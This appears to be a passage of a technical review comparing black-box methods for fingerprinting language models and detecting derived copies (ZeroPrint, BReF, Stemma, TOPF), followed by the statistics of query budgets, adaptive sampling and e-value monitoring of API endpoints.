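### How ZeroPrint works

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, introduced ZeroPrint, which needs only text from both models:

1. Take two base inputs from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Each consists of the words "Complete the following code:" and the first 20 words of a task.
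2. Make four perturbed versions of each base input. Each version replaces three random words with one of their ten nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word embeddings.
3. Send each of the ten inputs 20 times, which takes 200 queries per model.
4. Turn every input and answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and average the 20 answer embeddings for each input.
5. Subtract the base input's embedding from that of each perturbed version to get Δx, and do the same with the average answers to get Δy.
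6. For each base input, find the matrix J that best predicts the four output changes from the four input changes.
7. Average the two matrices. The score is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the source's matrix and those of the suspect's.

J is an estimate of the Jacobian, the table of slopes that shows how fast each output number changes with each input number. Step 6 uses ridge regression, which minimises

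Σⱼ ‖Δyⱼ − JΔxⱼ‖² + α‖J‖²

The second term penalises large slopes and keeps the estimate stable when there are few data. Shao, Chen and colleagues set α to 0.001.

Many of the substitute words are not synonyms. In one of the paper's examples, "Write a function that returns True" becomes "Book a function that returns Fact". The change in meaning matters less here than in a search for failures, because nobody grades the answers and both models receive the same altered text.

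### A one-dimensional example

Suppose every text had an embedding of just one number. The table gives invented changes for one base input with four perturbed versions.

| Δx | Δy, source | Δy, fine-tuned copy | Δy, unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| −0.1 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

In one dimension, ridge regression gives the slope

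J = Σ ΔxΔy / (Σ Δx² + α)

For the source, the slope is 0.051 / (0.100 + 0.001) = 0.50. The slope is 0.39 for the copy and −0.01 for the unrelated model.

A correlation needs more than one slope per model. If each answer had three numbers, the source's slopes might be 0.50, −0.20 and 0.30, the copy's 0.39, −0.10 and 0.30, and the unrelated model's −0.01, 0.20 and 0.50. The correlation with the source's slopes would then be 0.99 for the copy and −0.18 for the unrelated model.

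### What the estimated Jacobian contains

The input and output are each represented by 768 numbers, so the Jacobian has 589,824 slopes. ZeroPrint estimates them from four perturbed versions of each base input, which cover at most four of the 768 possible input directions. Ridge regression sets the slope in every other direction to zero.

The solution also has a simple form. If the columns of ΔX and ΔY are the four input and output changes, then

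J = ΔY (ΔXᵀΔX + αI)⁻¹ ΔXᵀ

Everything after ΔY depends only on the inputs, which are the same for both models. The Jacobian is therefore a re-weighted version of the output changes, and a tester could compare those changes directly.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, do so. They scale each change r to length 1, subtract the model's average change r̄, and average the products of the K matching changes in the source S and the suspect T:

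τ = (1/K) Σᵢ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

SetPrint reached a ROC AUC of 0.776 on the benchmark that Shao, Chen and colleagues used, also with 200 queries. Without subtracting the averages, it reached 0.755. ZeroPrint reached 0.721 when Han and colleagues ran it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the regression, because SetPrint also uses typing errors instead of word swaps and four base inputs instead of two. Still, it gives no evidence that estimating a Jacobian helps.

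In another experiment, Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's changes among the four perturbations of the same base input. The ROC AUC fell only from 0.776 to 0.746, so it is unclear how much the individual perturbations contribute. Shuffling across base inputs reduced it to 0.494, about chance level. The first drop may be small because all four changes are calculated by subtracting the same average answer to the base input, so the score partly compares the models' ordinary answers.

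### The theorem about gradients and outputs

Shao, Chen and colleagues justify ZeroPrint with a theorem that a gradient carries more information about a model's weights than an output does. It concerns a single unit of a neural network with one weight w:

y = f(wx + k), with gradient d = dy/dx = w f′(wx + k)

The input x is random, with a normal distribution around zero and standard deviation σ. Fisher information, I, measures how precisely an observation allows someone to estimate w. The theorem states that

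I(d) ≥ (c₁² / (2w²c₂²σ²) + 4) × I(y)

where c₁ = f′(k) and c₂ = f″(k). The proof has two halves:

- The quantity wx + k has a normal distribution with mean k and variance w²σ², so its information about w is 2/w². Since y is a function of this quantity, it cannot contain more.
- Near k, a straight line approximates f′. This gives d ≈ c₁w + c₂w²x, which has mean c₁w and variance c₂²w⁴σ². Its information about w is 2/w² multiplied by the bracket in the theorem.

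For SiLU, which many language models use as f, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5 at k = 0. With w = 1 and σ = 1, the gradient then has at least 4.5 times as much information as the output. The straight line is a rough approximation, though. At x = 2, it gives 1.5 for the slope of SiLU, and the true value is 1.09.

Even if the approximation were exact, the theorem would give ZeroPrint little support. It assumes that the observer does not know x, but a ZeroPrint tester chooses the input. If x and k are known, x is nonzero and f is strictly increasing, a single noiseless output determines w. The theorem also compares an output with the true gradient, which ZeroPrint never sees. ZeroPrint computes its Jacobian from the model's answers, and by the rule used in the first half of the proof, no calculation on those answers can add information about the weights. The proof also does not extend to a whole network.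 Moreover, information about the weights is not the same as information about ancestry, because fine-tuning changes the weights too.

### Results on 149 model instances

The evidence for ZeroPrint is therefore experimental. Its main test used LeaFBench, a benchmark from the earlier *SoK* paper. LeaFBench contains 149 model instances built from seven base models, none of them current. Some instances have different weights from their base model, for example after fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. Others keep the weights but add a system prompt, retrieved documents or different sampling settings.

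| Method | What it needs | ROC AUC | Derived models found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal states of both models | 0.896 | 63% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Weights of the source, text from the suspect | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Text and a trained classifier | 0.632 | 25% |

TRAP uses the source model's gradients to build strange inputs that make the source give a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer. ZeroPrint's lead over TRAP in ROC AUC is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either figure (0.013 and 0.027). The last column matters more to someone who might accuse a competitor. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs, ZeroPrint misses almost two thirds of the derived models.

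Shao, Chen and colleagues also tested closed models. Two fingerprints of GPT-4o mini had a similarity of 0.943, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 between GPT-4o mini and three models from other companies. This shows that the fingerprint is repeatable, but the test included no modified copies of a model.

Other groups have since tested ZeroPrint on different models. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured its ROC AUC at about 0.70 for each of three reasoning models and 0.69 to 0.83 for three ordinary ones. They attribute the weakness of text-based methods to random sampling, which affects long reasoned answers more.

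Prompt format also affects how well these methods recognise related models. Chat models normally receive a question inside a template with extra markers and sometimes a default system prompt, while base models receive it as plain text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports that ZeroPrint's ROC AUC was 0.617 when each model received its usual format and 0.807 when all received plain text. The same change raised the ROC AUC of a simpler method, which counts how often two models give the same next token on 5,000 inputs, from 0.556 to 0.988. A tester gains more from matching the formats than from choosing a more sophisticated score, but a commercial API may add a template that the tester cannot remove.

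### BReF compares changes in four probabilities

BReF, which Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) introduced in *Beyond QA Matching*, needs score access to both models. It works as follows:

1. Send each model 971 questions with four options, first unchanged and then after each of 13 fixed edits. This takes 971 × 14 = 13,594 queries. The edits are trivial, such as adding a space, writing "(A)" instead of "A.", or starting with "Please answer carefully."
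2. For every edit and option, compute the log-ratio r = ln(p after the edit) − ln(p before the edit). Each question gives 13 × 4 = 52 log-ratios per model.
3. Measure how strongly each model reacts to a question by the length e of its list of 52 numbers, treated as a vector. For each pair of models, keep the 25 questions with the highest √(e₁e₂), which is large only if both models react.
4. Join the 25 lists into one vector of 1,300 numbers per model. The score is (1 + cosine similarity) / 2.

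Step 3 selects questions only by the size of the reactions, so it does not directly favour questions on which the two models' answers shift in the same direction. The table shows step 4 for one question and one edit, with invented probabilities. Options C and D stay at 10% each throughout.

| Model | A and B before | A and B after | Log-ratios for A and B | Score against the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
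| Source | 60%, 20% | 50%, 30% | −0.18, 0.41 | 1 |
| Suspect 1 | 30%, 50% | 20%, 60% | −0.41, 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Suspect 2 | 60%, 20% | 66%, 14% | 0.10, −0.36 | 0.01 |

Suspect 1's most probable answer differs from the source's, but the edit shifts probability from A to B in both models. Suspect 2 starts with the same probabilities as the source, but the edit shifts probability from B to A.

### Finding the parent among 19 candidates

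Zeng and colleagues tested BReF on 34 open-weight models, most with about 7 billion parameters. The direct parent of 22 of these models is on public record. For each of the 22, the researchers used every method to rank up to 19 candidate parents. Random guessing would rank the right parent first for about one of the 22 models.

| Method | What the model must return | Queries per model | Parent ranked first | ROC AUC against other families |
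|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text | 8 | 5 of 22 (22.7%) | 0.703 |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 200 | 7 of 22 (31.8%) | 0.714 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 0.779 |
| Answer agreement | Label | 12,623 | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 0.857 |
| REEF | Internal states | 200 | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | 0.968 |
| BReF | Four probabilities | 13,594 | 22 of 22 (100%) | 1.000 |

Answer agreement is the share of BReF's edited questions on which two models choose the same option. Comparing models this way found twice as many parents as ZeroPrint, but took about 63 times as many queries. Model equality testing also found twice as many, with only a quarter more queries than ZeroPrint, although it scored lower than ZeroPrint on LeaFBench. The mix of models in this test may explain the reversal. Six of the 22 are quantised versions of their parents, so their answers should be very close to their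 parents' answers, and none of the 22 has an altered system prompt.

BReF's advantage over each of the other methods is statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. BReF found every parent that REEF found, plus seven that REEF ranked lower.

### Where BReF's advantage comes from

The comparison does not show that BReF is more efficient, because BReF used 68 times as many queries as ZeroPrint and received four probabilities from each query. Selecting 25 questions does not reduce the number of queries, since BReF has to query all 971 before selecting them. Zeng and colleagues state that they do not aim to reduce queries.

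The control experiments suggest that the probabilities account for much of the result. Comparing log-probabilities directly, without calculating how the edits changed them, found 19 of 22 parents. Using the log-ratios from all 971 questions also found 19. With 25 questions chosen at random, the average was 18. A tester who fixed such a set in advance would need only 350 queries per model and would still find far more parents than ZeroPrint did with 200. With so few cases, a difference between 19 and 22 is not statistically significant.

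The direction of the changes matters. When Zeng and colleagues compared only how strongly the models reacted to the same 25 questions, they found 14 parents, significantly fewer than 22.

BReF cannot run on the newest leading models that return no probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from repeated queries would work badly, because the log-ratio is very sensitive to rare answers. If an option appeared once in 100 repeats before an edit and never after it, BReF's lower limit of 10⁻¹² for probabilities would produce a log-ratio of −23, which would far outweigh the others. For open-weight models, collecting all the probabilities takes less than seven minutes on one graphics card. But a tester who has both sets of weights can also compare them directly, which Shao, Chen and colleagues describe as nearly perfect at identifying derived models.

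### How fragile the perfect score is

The 22 cases are not independent, because they come from only six model families and eight belong to Qwen. Even if they were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%, at 95% confidence.

The score also depends on the number of questions selected. BReF found all 22 parents with 25, 26 or 27 questions, but found 21 with 20 questions, 20 with 30 questions and 19 with 100 questions. Zeng and colleagues say they fixed the number at 25 beforehand. Even so, a perfect score that holds only in such a narrow range is probably partly luck, and 19 to 21 is a more realistic expectation for similar models.

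Reordering the answer options had a similar effect. With three other orders, BReF identified 20, 18 and 20 parents correctly, and every new error was in the Qwen family. With the options reversed, it found the parents of only four of the eight Qwen models.

Ranking is also easier than the task an owner usually faces. In this test, the true parent was always among the candidates, so the method only had to score it above the others. An owner with one source model and one suspect needs a threshold that works across all pairs. BReF separated parents perfectly from models of other families, but its ROC AUC fell to 0.897 when the alternatives were siblings or other close relatives. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that a suspect belongs to a family than that it comes from a particular member.

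### Using text from the suspect and probabilities from the source

Two recent methods use the full access that owners have to their own models. Stemma tests whether a suspect model repeats the distinctive mistakes of the owner's model, the source. It gives the source 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four orders. It keeps 40 questions on which the source usually picks the same wrong option by a clear margin, whatever the order, and an unrelated model rarely picks that option. The suspect then answers these 40 questions in all four orders, and the score is the share of its 160 answers that repeat the source's mistake.

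On 770 pairs of models in their usual prompt formats, Stemma reached a ROC AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.617 for ZeroPrint. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Stemma found 88% of the related pairs, while ZeroPrint found 19%. The 160-query figure excludes a preparatory step in which the suspect answers 100 other questions in each of six formats, so that the tester can pick a format that produces readable answers. This step adds 600 queries per suspect, though the answers are short.

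Yang and colleagues' method, TOPF, collects 20 answers from the suspect without any perturbation and calculates how probable each token is under the source and three unrelated reference models. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a fingerprint. The ROC AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 for the three reasoning models and 0.82 to 1.00 for the ordinary ones. Averaging over more answers raised the AUC, for example from 0.889 with three queries to 0.961 with 20 for Qwen3 8B.

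Neither method has been tested against a provider that tries to evade it. Stemma draws its questions from MMLU, which is public, so a provider could train a copied model to answer MMLU questions differently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin suggest using private questions to make this harder.

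## Dividing a fixed number of queries among inputs, perturbations and repeats

ZeroPrint uses its 200 queries on only two base inputs and their perturbed versions. The same 200 queries could test 200 different inputs once each. The better choice depends on whether the tester wants an average over many inputs or a measurement that needs several answers to the same input.

### The variance of an average

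Suppose a tester scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score of repeat k of perturbation j of input i is

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + bᵢ + pᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the average the tester wants to know, bᵢ is the effect of input i being easier or harder than average, pᵢⱼ is the effect of the wording, and sᵢⱼₖ is the random variation between repeats. The last three terms are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_b², σ_p² and σ_s².

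With n inputs, m perturbations of each and t repeats of each perturbation, the average score contains n values of b, nm values of p and nmt values of s. Averaging independent values divides their variance by their number, so

variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_p²/(nm) + σ_s²/(nmt)

The number of queries is nmt. When this number is fixed, the last term is the same however the tester divides the queries, and the first two terms are smallest when every query uses a new input.

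The table uses variances of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.15. They add up to 0.21, the variance of right-or-wrong scores when 70% are right. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average.

| Inputs | Perturbations per input | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.151 |

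All five rows use 200 queries. The first estimates the average score to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the last to within about 30. Extra repeats would hardly improve the last row's estimate. Even with a million repeats of each text, its standard error would be 0.148, because the two inputs may both happen to be easy.

A tester who treats the 200 answers in the last row as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.03 and miss the problem. The correct method is to average the answers for each input, then measure how much those averages vary.

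### Shared wordings, fixed benchmarks and expensive inputs

The formula assumes that each input has its own perturbations. If every question uses the same prompt template, a bad template lowers all the scores, and adding questions does not reduce this error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounts for this by adding the variance between templates divided by the number of templates. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a test with a single template has a standard error of at least two points.

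The first term of the formula also changes if the tester cares only about a fixed list of N questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the variance from choosing n of them at random by (1 − n/N). This variance is zero once the tester has asked all N questions, and further queries can only reduce the variation from wordings and repeats.

Messing tested these ideas on MMLU questions, using a small pilot to estimate the variances. The resulting plan was to ask new questions until none were left, then to use new wordings. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. Asking each question once, with one wording, worked well until the questions ran out. Its error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets it was about twice the plan's.

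If language models grade the answers, the choice of judge also adds variance. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 44% of the variance to differences between judges. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design but lower the error by only about another 5%.

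Repeats can pay off if new inputs are expensive. If each input costs C to write and check, each query costs q, and the tester uses one wording per input, the lowest error for a given amount of money comes from

t = √(C σ_s² / (q (σ_b² + σ_p²)))

With the variances above, this gives about ten repeats if each input costs $1 and each query costs 2.7 cents. If inputs are free, it gives less than one, so the tester sends each input once.

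### When one answer per input is not enough

Some methods compute a quantity for each input before averaging, and a single answer may contain no information about that quantity. B3IT, for example, checks whether a tie between two tokens has broken. If the stored answers are split evenly between the two tokens, a single new answer gives a distance of 0.5 whichever of them it contains, whether or not the model has changed. The tester needs at least two new answers to see that both tokens still appear.

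ZeroPrint has a similar problem because it correlates the changes in two models' answers. Random variation in the answers pulls the correlation towards zero. Suppose two related models have identical true changes with a variance of 1, and the noise in each measured change has a variance of 10/t. The correlation will then be about

1 / (1 + 10/t)

The expected correlation is 0.09 with one repeat, 0.67 with 20 and 0.80 with 40. More perturbations do not raise it, but they make the measured correlation less variable. If the changes are independent, the random spread of the measured correlation is proportional to 1/√K for K perturbations. With t repeats and a fixed product Kt, the expected correlation is largest relative to this spread at t = 10, which equals the ratio of noise to signal with one repeat. One repeat is therefore a poor choice here, although it is best for estimating an average.

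### What the budget experiments found

The table shows how three methods performed when their developers varied the number of queries. "Versions" includes the unperturbed text if the method uses it. Fingerprint auditing prompts an endpoint to choose from short lists and compares how often it picks each option.

| Method | Inputs × versions × repeats | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | 2 × 5 × 1 | 10 | ROC AUC 0.607 |
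| ZeroPrint | 2 × 5 × 20 | 200 | ROC AUC 0.720 |
| ZeroPrint | 2 × 15 × 20 | 600 | ROC AUC 0.778 |
| Fingerprint auditing, GLM-5.3 | 5 × 1 × 10 | 50 | 91.5% correct |
| Fingerprint auditing, DeepSeek Flash | 5 × 1 × 10 | 50 | 97.8% correct |
| Fingerprint auditing, both models | 5 × 1 × 50 | 250 | Above 99.5% correct |
| BReF | 971 × 4 × 1 | 3,884 | 15.6 of 22 parents |
| BReF | 971 × 13 × 1 | 12,623 | 21.0 of 22 parents |
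| BReF | 971 × 14 × 1 | 13,594 | 22 of 22 parents |

For ZeroPrint, Shao and colleagues found that performance levelled off after 20 repeats and that varying the number of base inputs from one to five made little difference. Raising the number of perturbations from four to 14 helped but tripled the number of queries. The researchers varied one number at a time, so their results do not show the best way to divide 200 queries. Using two inputs, each in 15 versions repeated seven times, would take 210 queries and test this more directly.

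With 50 queries, Chauvin and colleagues' B3IT detected changes better by sampling five prompts ten times each than by sampling one prompt 50 times. This is probably because an update can leave two tied tokens nearly tied on one prompt but is unlikely to do so on all five.

**Fingerprint auditing.** At the prices Miao and colleagues give, the gain from collecting 50 answers per question instead of 10 costs about one cent per audit of GLM-5.3. But their "correct decisions" score gives equal weight to 16 cases, made up of 15 substitutions and one honest endpoint. A test that always raised an alarm would therefore score 93.75%, which is higher than their test scores on GLM-5.3 with 10 answers. A score of 99.5% is still compatible with a false alarm rate of 8%.

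The number of repeats needed also depends on what is being measured. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, five answers per question were enough to identify a substitute correctly 98% of the time, and ten were enough 99.9% of the time. Estimating the share of rerouted requests took far more answers. With half the requests rerouted, going from 50 to 200 answers per question halved the typical error to 3.0 percentage points, as expected from the variance formula for repeats.

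BReF compares how small edits shift the probabilities of four answer options. Zeng and colleagues added the edits in five random orders and averaged the results. Five edits found 18.4 parents and eight found 18.6, though eight edits took 50% more queries. All five orders end with the same 13 edits, so the final result cannot vary between them, and its lack of variation is not evidence that it is reliable. BReF may use far more questions than it needs. Five edits on all 971 questions took 5,826 queries and found hardly more parents than a version that used 25 random questions and 350 queries, which found 18 on average.

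### A detector that levels off at nine rules

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbations to detect ambiguous questions, such as "When did the team win the championship?" Its black-box detector applies up to 11 fixed rules, which swap synonyms, change contractions, add a short prefix or replace the question word, and then measures how much the answers disagree. It applies these rules without interpreting the question, because a language model's paraphrase might keep only one of the possible meanings.

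| Rules | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.587 | 0.607 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.630 | 0.630 |

These results are for Qwen3 4B on 500 questions. Each value has a standard error of roughly 0.025 or more, so the dip at five rules is probably noise and the exact point where the curve levels off is uncertain. Even the best value is not far above chance.

Repeats alone did worse on these questions, with ten answers to the original wording giving a ROC AUC of 0.498 under the same scoring method. But with Llama 3.1 8B, repeats scored 0.552 and the rules 0.501, so perturbations are not always the better use of queries.

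### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 75%. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and different questions for each model, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the false alarm rate and the power. Detecting a two-point gap, 80% against 78%, would require about 6,500 questions per model.

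Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number, because a hard question then lowers both scores. Only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly reveal which is better. If their share is d and the gap in accuracy is δ, the tester needs

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

If the better model alone is right on 10% of the questions and the other alone on 5%, then d = 15% and δ = 5%, and the comparison takes about 470 shared questions, or 940 queries instead of 2,180. If the two models' answers were unrelated, d would be 35% and sharing questions would save no queries.

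The same calculation applies to one model before and after a perturbation. A tester who suspects that typing errors lower accuracy from 80% to 75% can send each question with and without them. The figure of 470 applies when the model answers each version once and each question has a different pattern of typing errors. If every question gets the same template change, the result covers only that change.

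### Sending more queries where answers vary

Sending an equal number of queries for every kind of input wastes some of them on inputs with predictable answers. Chen, Cai and colleagues studied this problem in *Did the Model Change?* (2021), using commercial APIs for speech, sentiment and facial expressions. Over a year, accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of API and dataset they compared. IBM's speech API lost seven points on spoken digits, largely because it mistook "four" for "five" more often.

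To find such changes, a tester estimates the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label receives each predicted label. The researchers' method, MASA, divides a labelled dataset into groups by true label and estimated difficulty. The uncertainty of group g is

σ_g² = 1 − Σⱼ (share of answers with label j)²

If p_g is the group's share of the dataset, the best number of queries for it, out of a total of N, is

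N_g = N × p_g σ_g / Σ p_g σ_g

Suppose half of a dataset is easy, with 98% of answers giving one label and 2% another, and the other half is hard, with answers split evenly between the two labels. The uncertainties σ are 0.20 and 0.71, so the best division of 200 queries is 44 for the easy half and 156 for the hard half. This division needs about 24% fewer queries than an even one to reach the same error. If only one of ten equal groups has any uncertainty, the reduction is 90%.

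The tester does not know the uncertainties in advance, so MASA estimates them as it goes:

1. Query two random inputs from each group.
2. Calculate (p_g / N_g) × (σ̂_g + (a/N_g)^¼) for each group, where σ̂_g is the estimated uncertainty, N_g is the number of queries so far and a is a positive constant.
3. Query another input from the group with the highest value, update its estimates and return to step 2.
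4. When the budget runs out, combine the groups' results in proportion to their shares of the dataset, and subtract the old confusion matrix.

The term containing *a* lets groups with few queries receive more. Without it, a group whose first two answers agreed would have an estimated uncertainty of zero and receive no more queries. The weighting in step 4 prevents the extra queries on hard groups from biasing the result.

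MASA needed over 50% fewer queries than random sampling to reach the same error, and up to 90% fewer in some cases. The APIs were classifiers from 2020 and 2021, but researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates more repeats to the answers on which a judge's scores vary most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between new programming tasks and repeats. With 1,100 answers per model configuration, its confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many answers to produce intervals that narrow.

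For perturbed versions of benchmark questions, *Position* (2025) proposes a simpler procedure that estimates each question's uncertainty from a small pilot and then uses the estimates to divide the remaining queries in one step. These estimates can be wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, three pilot answers have a 73% chance of being all right or all wrong. The question's estimated uncertainty is then zero, so it gets no further queries. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make this procedure less efficient than dividing the queries evenly.

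### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A tester can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but with ordinary p-values this raises the false alarm rate. Suppose nothing has changed, and the tester calculates a p-value after every 20 queries and stops at the first one below 5%. Each look is another chance to get a low p-value, and a tester who stops there never sees whether it would have risen again. The false alarm rate is about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 32% with 50, and it approaches 100% if the tester can continue indefinitely.

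E-values let the tester check the results at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a reference endpoint answers "yes" to a question half the time, and the tester suspects that the endpoint under test does so 80% of the time. The tester starts with $1 and multiplies it after each answer by

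(probability of the answer under the suspicion) / (probability under the null hypothesis)

The money is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after a "yes" and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after a "no". If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the game is fair. The tester reports a difference when the money reaches $20.

The false alarm rate is then at most 5%, however often the tester looks. If the chance of reaching $20 were higher than 1 in 20, a bettor who always stopped there would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general rule, Ville's inequality:

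P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the suspicion is correct, the tester needs about 17 answers on average, though seven "yes" answers in a row are enough, because 1.6⁷ = 26.8. A one-sided test planned for exactly five answers would need all five to be "yes", which gives a p-value of 3.1%, so being able to stop at any time requires some extra queries.

According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), this procedure is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the lower limit at which the tester accepts the null hypothesis. It can therefore run until the budget is gone. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) recommends e-values for API tests because runs often end early when money runs out or a provider withdraws a model.

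*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to estimating accuracy. It uses other models' past results to choose the most informative questions, and updates a confidence interval after each answer. The interval remains valid whenever the tester stops, even if the predictions based on those results are poor.

### E-values in continuous monitoring

The simple betting scheme reacts slowly after a long period without change. After 100 answers from an unchanged endpoint, the tester's $1 will typically have shrunk to less than a billionth of a dollar. If the endpoint then starts answering "yes" 80% of the time, the tester needs about 130 more answers to reach $20. Restarting with a new dollar every day avoids this, but each restart adds another chance, of up to 5%, of a false alarm.

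In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use e-values in a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests, turns the answers into embeddings and compares them with a stored baseline. It converts the resulting p-values into e-values and accumulates the evidence over time. One standard conversion, e = 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 1% into an e-value of 5. Two such results from independent tests multiply to 25, which is enough to report a change at the 5% level.

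In controlled tests, the system detected a different model family, a new version, 8-bit weights and different serving software at the first check after the change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests. Accumulating evidence across checks can reveal a change too small for a single check to detect, but it takes far more queries than B3IT, which uses 15 per check.

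The false alarm rate may exceed the theoretical 5% limit because every check uses the same baseline. If the baseline answers were unusual by chance, the answers in all later checks will tend to differ from them. Multiplying e-values from such checks does not guarantee the 5% limit, and Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine theirs. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.
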